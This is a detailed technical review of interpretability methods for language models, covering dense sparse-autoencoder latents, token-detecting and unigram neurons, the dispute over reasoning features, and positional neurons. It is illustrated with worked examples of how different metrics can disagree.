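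Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Scores rose with activation frequency in both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

Dorrell explains the pairs with an autoencoder that has to encode a single number $x$. A latent's value can't be negative, so the autoencoder stores a baseline $b$ and uses one latent for how far $x$ is above $b$ and another for how far it is below. With an L1 penalty and near-perfect reconstruction, the loss is the average distance $|x-b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

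If $x$ is zero on 60% of tokens and positive on the rest, the median is zero, no values lie below it, and the autoencoder needs only one latent, active on 40% of tokens. If $x$ is zero on only 20% of tokens and positive on the rest, the median is above zero and the autoencoder needs two latents with opposite directions. Neither can be active on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell also proved that two latents are always enough for one number, even if a few tokens have unusually high values.

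This fits the 10–50% range that Sun and colleagues give for dense latents, although they also mention reports of latents above 50%. The proof assumes an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, so it doesn't guarantee a 50% limit for the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use an L0 penalty. As another sign that the pairs come from the ban on negative values, Dorrell notes that they disappear under AbsoluteTopK, which allows negative values.

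The number of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of dense directions, depending on the activation rule. The 10% cut-off can also split a pair. If one latent fires on 45% of tokens and the other on 6%, only the first counts as dense.

### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, each with its own test. One class tracks position, another promotes next tokens starting with a particular letter, and a third seems to follow the current topic of a text. The other three are latents aligned with the first principal component, "meaningful-word" latents and "nullspace" latents.

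Meaningful-word latents respond mainly to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues measured how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a latent fires, using about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical labels. They scored this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The cut-off for the class was 0.75, and many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8.

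Both the predictor and the outcome are yes-or-no, so this AUC is the average of two percentages. If 90% of the tokens on which a latent fires are meaningful words, and 60% of the tokens on which it doesn't fire are other words, the AUC is 0.75. Such a latent qualifies even though 40% of the tokens on which it doesn't fire are meaningful words.

Nullspace latents are harder to recognise from the text that activates them. A language model's last step, the unembedding, multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on these scores. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the weakest effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder weight lies in them. At layer 25, the share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three-quarters of the remaining latents were dense, and these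 dense latents made up 40% of all those in that autoencoder.

A direction that barely affects the scores directly can still change how confident the model is, because RMSNorm rescales the whole vector to a standard length before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and a perpendicular part that barely affects them has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the second part, the first would have length 1, and every difference between scores would be 1.67 times as large. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1.2, the model gives the likelier one a probability of 77%. Removing the second part raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%.

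To see whether any latents work this way, Sun and colleagues removed the information along a latent's direction and measured the change in entropy, the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They tested latents with more than 0.3 of their weight in the weak directions, using one from each pair, and compared them with 50 random latents. Removing some of these latents changed the entropy far more than removing the random ones. The effect was especially large for latent 14325, and removing it made the model more confident. The effect shrank considerably when they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, as expected under this mechanism. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its partner also correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

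This is the best evidence that a dense latent can have a specific function. But several other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so classifying a latent as a nullspace latent doesn't establish what it does.

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents overall. At layer 25, the nullspace and letter classes alone could account for up to 60%, so the share explained must be lower in some other layers. They expect some of the unexplained latents to be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also note that a set of dense latents may span the right subspace without any single latent aligning with a feature. Dense latents are often active together, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the same activations equally well with a different choice of axes.

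### Dense features in a transcoder

Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of their ten features. Most of these concern grammar or how text divides into tokens, and they include features for content words, newlines, commas and possible ends of clauses. With 30 million features available, Chen and Batson had expected feature splitting to break up such general features. Because the features survived, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have an interpretable role.

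They found no antipodal pairs. Features 2 and 9 have the most nearly opposite meanings (one fires where a sentence is unlikely to end, the other where a sentence or clause could end), but their similarity is only −0.14. The features for content words, newlines and commas have similarities of about +0.5 with one another.

This doesn't contradict Sun's result, because the dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so if the input varies in both directions along a line, the output must too. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output. Its features describe transformations, and opposite inputs don't have to produce opposite outputs. Chen and Batson say there is no logical reason to expect pairs. Selecting only ten features also makes pairs easier to miss, because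 a feature's partner can be much less frequent.

### Where the researchers disagree

Google DeepMind's work and Sun's both use the 10% cut-off, so it explains little of the conflict between them. The choice of cut-off would still affect any estimate of how many dense latents are interpretable, because a lower one includes more part-of-speech latents, which are relatively easy to interpret, and a higher one leaves mostly paired latents.

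Much more depends on what researchers mean by "interpretable". Dense latents do well on some tests and badly on others.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person can see from the text what activates it | meaningful-word latents; six of the ten transcoder features | nullspace latents |
| It reappears with a new random seed | the dense subspace as a whole | many individual dense latents |
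| Removing it has a specific effect on the model | latent 14325 | several other nullspace latents |

Someone who reads the passages that activate latent 14325 would probably call it noise, and the tokens it promotes are mostly ones that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Smith and colleagues judged interpretability by how well written descriptions predict activations, so a latent like this would count against an autoencoder in their evaluation, whereas it counts in favour of dense latents in Sun's.

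Researchers still disagree about whether to penalise latents that activate often. Sun and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to such penalties and prefer methods that can represent features that aren't sparse. Smith and colleagues considered the penalty worth sharing but were unsure whether it was an improvement. Researchers could settle this by training autoencoders with and without the penalty on the same activations and comparing how well each reconstructs the dense subspace. If the penalised autoencoder reconstructs it equally well using many rarer latents, it has only split the dense ones. If it does worse, it has discarded information that the model may use, such as the signal that regulates its confidence.

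Chen and Batson suspect that all of their unexplained dense latents have a role, while Sun and colleagues expect some of theirs to be mixtures of sparse features. Larger dictionaries could help distinguish the two, because they have room for a separate latent for each feature in a mixture, and the dense latent that represented the mixture should then fire less often. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the latents aligned with the first principal component persisted at every dictionary size they tried, which suggests that these at least aren't mixtures.

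## Token-level features

How often a latent is active doesn't show what it responds to. In the simplest case, it responds to a particular token, whatever the surrounding text is about. Several papers report units like this, but they differ on how closely a unit's activity has to track the token, and on whether that token is the current one or the next.

### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors among the neurons of OPT, using over 5 million tokens of text. A neuron qualifies if it passes three steps:

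1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. The researchers list every token that activates the neuron at least 95% of the times it occurs.
3. The listed tokens together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

OPT-66B has 5,351 token-detecting neurons, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title", " title" and " titles", where the leading space is part of the token. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but different layers mostly cover different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000.

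A detector can have more than five tokens on its list, because the limit of five applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of activations. One neuron in layer 10 detects eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself", but rare forms such as " Himself" account for few of its activations. Step 2 is also stricter for rare tokens. A token that occurs fewer than 20 times has to activate the neuron every time, because even one miss in 19 occurrences lowers its rate to 94.7%.

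All of these steps exclude the start-of-text marker. If a neuron fires on the marker in 2,500 texts and on 100 assorted words, counting the marker would put 96% of its activations on one token, and the neuron would be classified as a detector of that token. Excluding the marker leaves only the 100 scattered activations, so the neuron doesn't qualify. The marker also always comes first, so a neuron that responds to it can't be distinguished from one that responds to the first position.

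### Two percentages for one token

Steps 2 and 3 measure different things. Suppose a latent is active 1,000 times in a dataset, 970 of them on the token " bank", which occurs 20,000 times in total. The token accounts for 97% of the latent's activations, but the latent is active on only 4.9% of the token's occurrences. Only the first percentage clears the 95% limit.

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading passages that activate it, which makes the second percentage easier to miss than the first. Nearly every passage they read would have " bank" highlighted, but they wouldn't see the 19,030 occurrences that don't activate the latent. Something else in the text must determine which occurrences activate it, perhaps whether the passage is about rivers.

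A latent can also fire every time a token appears and still not be token-level, because it fires mostly on other tokens. If it fires on all 20,000 occurrences of " bank" and on 180,000 other tokens, " bank" accounts for only 10% of its activity. Such a latent might represent finance.

### Unigram neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, combine both directions in one number. Their models use an activation function called GELU, whose output is hardly ever exactly zero, so a rule that counts every nonzero value as active would be useless. They instead measure how much of the variation in a neuron's value a property of the token explains:

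$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation and $y$ is 1 on tokens that have the property and 0 on the rest. The share of tokens with the property is $\beta$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The result is 1 if the property completely determines the neuron's value and 0 if knowing the property doesn't help predict it.

When a unit is either on or off and the token is rare, the result is close to the product of the two percentages above. For the " bank" latent, the result is about 0.97 × 0.0485, or 4.7%. For a unit exactly at both of Voita's 95% limits, it would be about 90%.

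The tests give different results when activations vary in strength. The table compares the " bank" latent with two invented neurons that respond to a token making up 0.1% of the text.

| Unit | Share of activations on the token | Share of the token's occurrences that activate it | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The " bank" latent, either on or off | 97% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| A neuron with a value of 1 on half of the token's occurrences, 9 on the other half, and 0 elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 61% |
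| A neuron with a value of 10 on the token, 0.1 on a tenth of all other tokens, and 0 on the rest | 1% | 100% | 99% |

The first neuron is a perfect token detector by Voita's test, but the token doesn't explain 39% of its variance because something else also affects how strongly it fires. The second fails Voita's test because of thousands of weak activations that barely affect the variance. Which measure is more useful depends on whether weak activations affect the rest of the model.

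Gurnee and colleagues describe a unigram neuron in words, as one that fires nearly every time a certain word or fragment appears and hardly ever otherwise. They ran their tests on "universal" neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds, and the numerical cut-off they used to select neurons applies to this universality. For each neuron, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of four other models, averaged the four correlations, and subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the other models' neurons. A neuron is universal if the difference is above 0.5. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualify.

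Unigram neurons are the most common type in this group, but the group excludes any neuron without a counterpart in the other models, even if it tracks its token perfectly. The prevalence of unigram neurons therefore can't be compared with that of the 5,351 detectors in OPT-66B, which didn't have to meet this requirement. Gurnee and colleagues also observed 105 neurons that respond to the start marker, whereas Voita and colleagues deliberately excluded such neurons.

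The result also depends on which properties the researchers test. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests for properties such as "contains a digit" and "is all capitals". For 18 of the 26 letters, they found universal neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. They treat these as a subclass of unigram neurons. If such a neuron fires on hundreds of different words, it fails Voita's first step, since no five tokens will cover 95% of its activity.

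Other neurons depend on the previous token. One fires when that token contains a comma, and Gurnee and colleagues found many more by shifting the labels by one position. Almost anything can follow a comma, so if researchers tested only the current token, the neuron would seem to respond to context in some complicated way.

### Tokens in context

If the " bank" latent fires only in passages about rivers, it is a "token in context" feature. The 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues has a section titled "Are 'Token in Context' Features Real?". Bricken's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, reprints the paper, including this section.

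There is good reason to ask, because an autoencoder can benefit from learning such latents even if the language model represents the word and the subject separately. Suppose the model represents " bank" with a direction $u$ and rivers with a perpendicular direction $v$, both of length 1. On " bank" in a passage about rivers, the activation vector is $u+v$. The autoencoder can reconstruct it in two ways:

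- Two latents, one for each direction, each have a value of 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.
- One latent has the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and a value of $\sqrt2$. The penalty is $1.41\lambda$.

The reconstruction is identical, but the combined latent has a 29% lower L1 penalty. Its L0 penalty is 50% lower, because one latent is active instead of two.

Token-in-context latents have the drawback of taking up more of the dictionary. Representing 1,000 words and 100 subjects separately takes 1,100 latents, while representing every combination takes 100,000. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so a rise in token-in-context latents with dictionary size wouldn't show that the model itself represents the combinations as units. Stronger evidence would be a prediction that depends on the combination, such as a high probability for certain next words after a river " bank" that neither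 the word nor the subject makes likely alone.

A description can also make an ordinary token detector sound contextual. Bricken reports a latent that fires mainly on "pone" as an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. If "pone" seldom occurs elsewhere, the latent may fire on almost every occurrence, and the words "in citations" would then add nothing to the definition. Only the second percentage, the share of the token's occurrences that activate the latent, can show whether this is the case.

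### What activates a latent and what it promotes

All of these tests classify a unit by its input. Researchers can also classify a unit by its output, meaning the next tokens it makes more or less likely. The two methods can produce very different labels for the same unit.

Sun and colleagues define alphabet latents, a class of dense latent described earlier, entirely by their effect on the model's output. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding to estimate how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The latent counts as an alphabet latent if at least 90% of the 100 tokens with the largest increases, or of the 100 with the largest decreases, begin with the same character, ignoring a leading space.

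In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 114 latents pass, and 21 of them are dense by the 10% criterion. One that affects tokens beginning with R is active on 16% of all tokens. Others are narrower. For example, one for tokens beginning with "br" is active on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this variety to feature splitting.

Earlier research on feature absorption looked at latents for the first letter of the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. In the phrase "red car", an input latent for R fires on "red" because "red" begins with R. An output latent that promotes C might also fire on "red", because "car" is a likely next word. Calling both "first-letter latents" would combine two unrelated groups.

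A token detector's name can be misleading if it is based only on the neuron's input or only on its output. Voita and colleagues examined the vector that each detector adds to the residual stream and found that over 80% of these vectors point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires on "school" raises the scores for "district", "girl" and "boy", and lowers the scores for "school" and "schools".

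Tests of a latent's effect on the output must specify which tokens to count. Bricken compares the "pone" latent with its closest match from a second model. The two activate on almost the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows "pone" in these citations, and the negative correlation comes from small effects on thousands of unlikely tokens. Across the latents in the two models, effects agreed much better when compared only on the tokens that actually came next. Sun's test avoids most of the problem by considering only the 100 tokens whose scores a latent raises most and the 100 it lowers most.

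### The dispute over reasoning features

One disagreement about reasoning centres on whether features track tokens or something more abstract. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 19 and searched it for latents involved in reasoning.

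They started from words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, looked for words that were much more common in the reasoning, and chose ten. They had in mind words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Each latent then gets a score:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu(i,D_R)}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_R)}\,H_i^{0.7}-\frac{\mu(i,D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j\mu(j,D_{\neg R})}$$

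$D_R$ contains the tokens from two before each chosen word to three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. $\mu$ is the average value of latent $i$ on a set of tokens, and dividing it by the sum over all latents gives the latent's share of the total activity. The factor $H_i$, a normalised entropy, lowers the score of latents that respond to only a few of the ten words. The researchers inspected the top 0.3% of latents, about 200 candidates, by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

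Their causal evidence comes from steering, adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They first tried all 46 latents on a set of mathematics problems, MATH-500. Accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point for nine latents, changed little or fell by up to 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for eight. They then tested the best nine, and a tenth that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks. The largest gain from any of the ten was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Another latent made the reasoning on MATH-500 20.5% longer and raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0%.

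Other researchers select latents by comparing reasoning with non-reasoning text, or test them by moving their activations from one run to another. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped the activations of a small set of "CoT-reasoning features" from a run with step-by-step reasoning into one without it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many such latents just detect words that are common in written reasoning. They tested this on six models, including the one Galichin's team used, for which they also used the same autoencoder. They took 64-token passages from two collections of written reasoning and from general web text, and recorded each latent's highest value in each passage. They ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, which is the average of these values on reasoning passages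 minus the average on web passages, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 for each model, layer and collection.

For each candidate latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few into web text. In the simplest version, they added three tokens to a 64-token passage, either at the front, spread throughout, or in place of other words. They also tried two- and three-word sequences and tokens with their usual preceding context. They compared the passages with and without the insertions, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each latent by the method that had the strongest effect.

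An effect counts as large if $d$ is at least 0.8, medium if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and small if it is between 0.2 and 0.5. Latents with $d$ below 0.2, or without a statistically significant effect, count as context-dependent. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of candidates for which 30 tokens account for more than half of the latent's total activation.

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Context-dependent | Over half on 30 tokens |
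|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, layer 19 | s1K (mathematics) | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | s1K | 58% | 13% | 19% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% | – |

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of candidates activate after a few tokens are inserted, but that range includes small effects. Two bell curves with the same width and a $d$ of 0.2 still overlap by 92%, so a latent can be counted when its usual response has barely changed. Large effects account for 23–66% of candidates in the main experiments and no more than 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. On General Inquiry, the total for both Gemma 2 models is 43%, slightly below the published range.

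Inserting tokens tests whether they are enough to raise the latent's activity, but not whether the latent is active only on those tokens. The last column is closer to a test of the second question, and the two results can disagree. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, inserted tokens affected 90% of the candidates, but only 32% had most of their activation on 30 tokens. Many of these latents respond to certain words but also to much else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a latent responding to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning.

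The size of the response also depends on whether we use the mean or the median. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertions closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertions closed only 36% of the gap between medians. A few very strong responses probably explain the difference.

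The context-dependent latents went through a second test, in which a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each latent detects and then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that kept the reasoning but brought the latent below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues tested 248 latents this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

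This is strong evidence that none of these latents responds only to reasoning. It is harder to judge how demanding the test is, because no latent passed. Running it on a latent with a well-established meaning, such as the one for Arabic script, would show whether almost any latent fails when someone searches persistently for counterexamples.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect verbal cues. Suppose reasoning text produces a cue of strength $a$ in one direction and a varied component of strength $b$ spread evenly over $m$ other directions. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ and perpendicular dictionary directions, the best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. If $a=1$, $b=3$, $m=900$ and $\lambda/2=0.3$, the cue's value in the code is 0.7. Each of the other coordinates is typically about $3/\sqrt{900}=0.1$, so nearly all of them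 become zero. The varied component starts with nine times the cue's squared length, but the code keeps less than 0.3% of it.

The calculation assumes the dictionary has only these evenly spread directions available, but a real autoencoder could learn a direction for a common pattern of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for the experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

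The two papers conflict less than their titles imply. Ma and colleagues chose their own 100 candidate features for each comparison and didn't test the 46 selected by Galichin and colleagues. They also define a reasoning feature by the inputs that activate it. The feature must stay inactive when reasoning words appear in other text and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. Galichin and colleagues selected latents for their activity around reasoning words, so many would probably fail the first condition. Their main claim is about the latents' effect on output, namely that amplifying them changes how the model reasons.

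Steering also doesn't establish that a latent represents reasoning, because a latent that only makes the model write "wait" more often could lengthen its reasoning and improve its answers. Galichin and colleagues report that the ten words play a functional role in the model's reasoning ability, which makes this explanation more plausible. To test it, researchers could insert the same words at the same rate without steering and see whether accuracy rises as much.

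Ma and colleagues tried steering with three latents in Gemma 3 12B and saw no improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. They used a different model and chose latents differently, so their results don't refute the gains Galichin reported. But they show that a latent can rank high when reasoning is compared with other text and still not improve reasoning when used for steering.

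Three members of Galichin's team found a similar problem in another kind of model, though not in reply to Ma's paper. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They looked for latents that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models than on text from other mathematical models, by a factor of at least about 2.3. Of the 50 latents they found, 40 responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and other formatting, and the other ten to mathematical content or the structure of a solution.

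That study concerns a model that grades reasoning, so it doesn't establish whether the original 46 latents are token-level. A direct test would be to insert the ten reasoning words into ordinary text, count how many of the 46 activate, and check how often each one activates on reasoning that contains none of the words.

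## Positional features

Some units respond to a token's position, regardless of which token it is. Position can be measured from the start of the context (the text the model receives), the sentence or the paragraph. Researchers have tested for this response with mutual information, explained variance and rank correlation. A unit can get a perfect score on one of these measures and zero on another.

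### Mutual information with position

Voita and colleagues began looking for positional neurons after their search for dead ones turned up OPT neurons that never fire except on the first few tokens of a text. For each neuron, they calculate the mutual information between whether it is active and the token's position, which runs from 1 to $T=2{,}048$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. They use only texts that fill the whole context, so every position is equally common and the formula is

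$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{pos=1}^{T}\left[f_{pos}\log\frac{f_{pos}}{f}+(1-f_{pos})\log\frac{1-f_{pos}}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_{pos}$ is the neuron's activation frequency at one position and $f$ is its overall frequency. If the frequency is the same at every position, both logarithms are zero and so is $I$. A neuron counts as positional if $I$ is above 0.05.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. The highest possible score is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2, so a cut-off of 0.05 is easier to pass in base 2. The examples below use natural logarithms. The derivation in the paper's appendix also has a misprint in its first line, which divides by the probability of each position instead of multiplying by it. Code based on that line would give scores about 4.2 million times too high.

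The test needs a fair number of texts. With $R$ texts, each $f_{pos}$ is an average of $R$ yes-or-no values, so chance differences between positions raise the score of a neuron that fires moderately often by about $1/(2R)$. Such a neuron would score about 0.05 with ten texts and about 0.0005 with a thousand, even if its firing didn't depend on position.

Gurnee and colleagues follow the same procedure for GPT-2, but they don't state a cut-off. Nor do they explain when a GELU neuron counts as active. (Their variance formula for unigram neurons needs a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't apply directly to position.)

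### Explained variance and rank correlation

Explained variance avoids the question of what counts as active. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used it on recurrent translation networks. They report how much of the variance in a neuron's value disappears once the word's position in the sentence is known. In symbols, this is

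$$1-\frac{\sum_{pos}p(pos)\,\sigma^2(v\mid pos)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's value and $p(pos)$ is the share of words at each position. In one English–Spanish model, position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464 and 0.7% of the variance of neuron 260, whose value depends almost entirely on the current word. Bau and colleagues set no cut-off.

The percentages explained by position and by word can overlap, because words and positions are related. For example, a full stop usually comes last. For neuron 124, position explains 77% and the word explains 48%, which add up to 125%.

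Sun and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with another, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. They project the residual stream onto a latent's decoder direction, which gives a number for every token, and correlate this number with three distances:

- the distance from the last full stop, for sentence-tracking latents
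- the distance from the last newline, for paragraph-tracking latents
- the distance from the beginning of the input, for context-tracking latents

A latent belongs to a class if $\rho$ is above 0.4 or below −0.4. Sun and colleagues chose this threshold after plotting the correlations and seeing separate groups of outliers. They used 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and tested only dense latents.

### Four invented units

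The table shows the results of the tests for four invented units on texts of 2,048 tokens. For the rank correlation, the unit's value serves as the projection, and the table gives the absolute value of $\rho$.

| Unit | Mutual information | Rank correlation with position | Variance explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on exactly the middle half of positions | 0.69 | 0 | 100% |
| Always active, with a value that rises steadily along the text | 0 | 1 | 100% |
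| Active on exactly the first 17 positions | 0.048 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Active on 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second | 0.052 | 0.28 | 10% |

The middle-half unit has the highest possible mutual information with position, because position determines whether it is active and it is active half the time. Its rank correlation is zero because the rise at the start of the active stretch cancels the fall at the end. The rising unit is always active, so knowing the position removes no uncertainty about whether it is active, and the mutual information is zero.

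Position also completely determines when the 17-position unit is active, but the unit narrowly fails the 0.05 cut-off. With base-2 logarithms, it would score 0.069 and pass. The 66%/34% unit passes, even though position leaves most of its activity unexplained.

This happens because a unit's mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether it is active at all, which is small for a unit that is nearly always off:

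$$I\le -f\ln f-(1-f)\ln(1-f)$$

With natural logarithms, a neuron active on fewer than about 0.9% of tokens can't reach the 0.05 threshold, even if its activity depends entirely on position. A neuron that fires only on the first five tokens scores 0.017, so some of the neurons that prompted the search would fail the test. Neurons that respond only to a start marker at position 1 score 0.004.

Dividing $I$ by this upper limit gives the share of the uncertainty that position removes. The share is 100% for the 17-position unit and 7.5% for the 66%/34% unit, which reverses their ranking by $I$.

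Context length changes the result too. In 512-token contexts, a unit active on the first 17 positions has a frequency of 3.3% and a score of 0.146, nearly three times the cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues used 512-token contexts to compare neurons between models. If they also used them for the position test, their scores aren't on the same scale as Voita's.

Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it detects only overall trends. Suppose a neuron alternates between on and off in stretches of equal length. With one full cycle per context, $|\rho|$ is 0.87. It falls to 0.43 with two cycles and 0.29 with three, which is below Sun's cut-off, but mutual information is 0.69 in all three cases.

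### Why projection and activation can disagree

Sun and colleagues correlate position with the projection because they think the direction itself carries the information, whether or not the latent's value exceeds its JumpReLU threshold. Suppose the projection rises steadily from −5 to 5 over a text and the latent is active only above 4. The latent is then off for the first 90% of the text, and all those tokens are tied at zero. As a result, the rank correlation with position is 1 for the projection but 0.52 for the activation.

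The projection can also correlate with position when the latent's activity doesn't, because a latent's encoder direction, which determines when it fires, can differ from its decoder direction. For example, a latent might fire on a fifth of tokens, all plural nouns scattered evenly through the text, and contribute a value of 2. Its decoder direction might also overlap slightly with a direction the model uses for position, which adds an amount that rises from −3 to 3 over the text. The encoder can cancel this amount, so the latent still fires only on plural nouns. But the projection includes it, and its rank correlation with position is about 0.92. The latent would count as context-tracking even though its activity doesn't depend on position.

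A simple check would be to calculate both correlations. If only the projection correlates with position, the direction carries positional information, but the latent may not be a useful detector of it.

Using projections also affects the number of latents classed as context-tracking, because dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. If the directions are exactly opposite, the two projections differ only in sign, as do the two correlations. If both latents are dense, either both pass the test or neither does. Ten context-tracking latents might therefore represent only five directions, ignoring sign.

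### Newlines and paragraphs

Sun and colleagues found that latent 8680 in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Newlines often mark these beginnings, but they also separate list items, lines of code and lines of verse. The latent did not respond when the researchers added newlines that were only formatting. They concluded that its direction tracks real paragraph breaks and that distance from the last newline is only a proxy.

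The proxy can badly underrate a latent that tracks position in a paragraph. Suppose the latent's projection rises steadily across a 100-token paragraph. If the only newline comes just before the paragraph, the rank correlation between the projection and the measured distance is 1. If there is also a line break every ten tokens, the distance resets at each break while the projection keeps rising, and the correlation falls to 0.10. Whether such a latent is found could therefore depend on how much of the test data is lists and code.

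Full stops are also unreliable markers of sentence endings. They appear in abbreviations and decimal numbers, and many sentences end in a question mark instead.

Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so latents that correlate strongly with distance from one usually correlate with distance from the other. In their overview of dense latents by layer, Sun and colleagues put each latent in only one class. They classify latents that pass both tests as sentence-tracking because they have more confidence in the sentence test, so the number of paragraph-tracking latents is a minimum. They also suggest that a latent that passes both tests may be a mixture of two related directions in the model, one for sentences and one for paragraphs.

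### Position neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues sort positional neurons by how their activation frequency changes along the text. Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly. Others always fire in one range of positions and never fire in another, typically with a single point separating the two. A third type has only one of these ranges, and the rest have neither, though their activation frequency still varies with position. The clearest cases show the same pattern in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code, so they probably aren't responding to words that tend to come early or late in one kind of document.

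In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, ten strongly oscillatory neurons in the second layer have active ranges with similar shapes. The ranges are shifted relative to one another, so together the neurons cover every position and none is redundant.

Across OPT models, positional neurons become more common and then less common within roughly the first third of the layers, and do so again in the remaining layers, where the patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position to detect simple local patterns and later to handle longer contexts.

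Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, while larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and those that reach only one become more common. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on absolute position, although every OPT model receives it as part of its input.

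The evidence for the change in neuron types is good, because the same test was used on every model. The conclusion about how much larger models rely on position is weaker, because a model could represent position in how strongly its neurons fire, which this test ignores, or spread it over many neurons that each score below the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 neurons fire independently, each on 55% of tokens in the first half of a text and 45% in the second. Each neuron scores only 0.005, but counting the active neurons is enough to tell which half a token is in with 99.9% accuracy.

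Training length is another possible explanation. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model and found strong positional neurons after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches, but oscillatory ones only after 300,000. Larger models are usually trained with larger batches, so they get fewer updates from the same amount of text. If this was true of OPT, it may partly explain why the large models lack oscillatory neurons. Training a large and a small model for the same number of updates would separate the two explanations.

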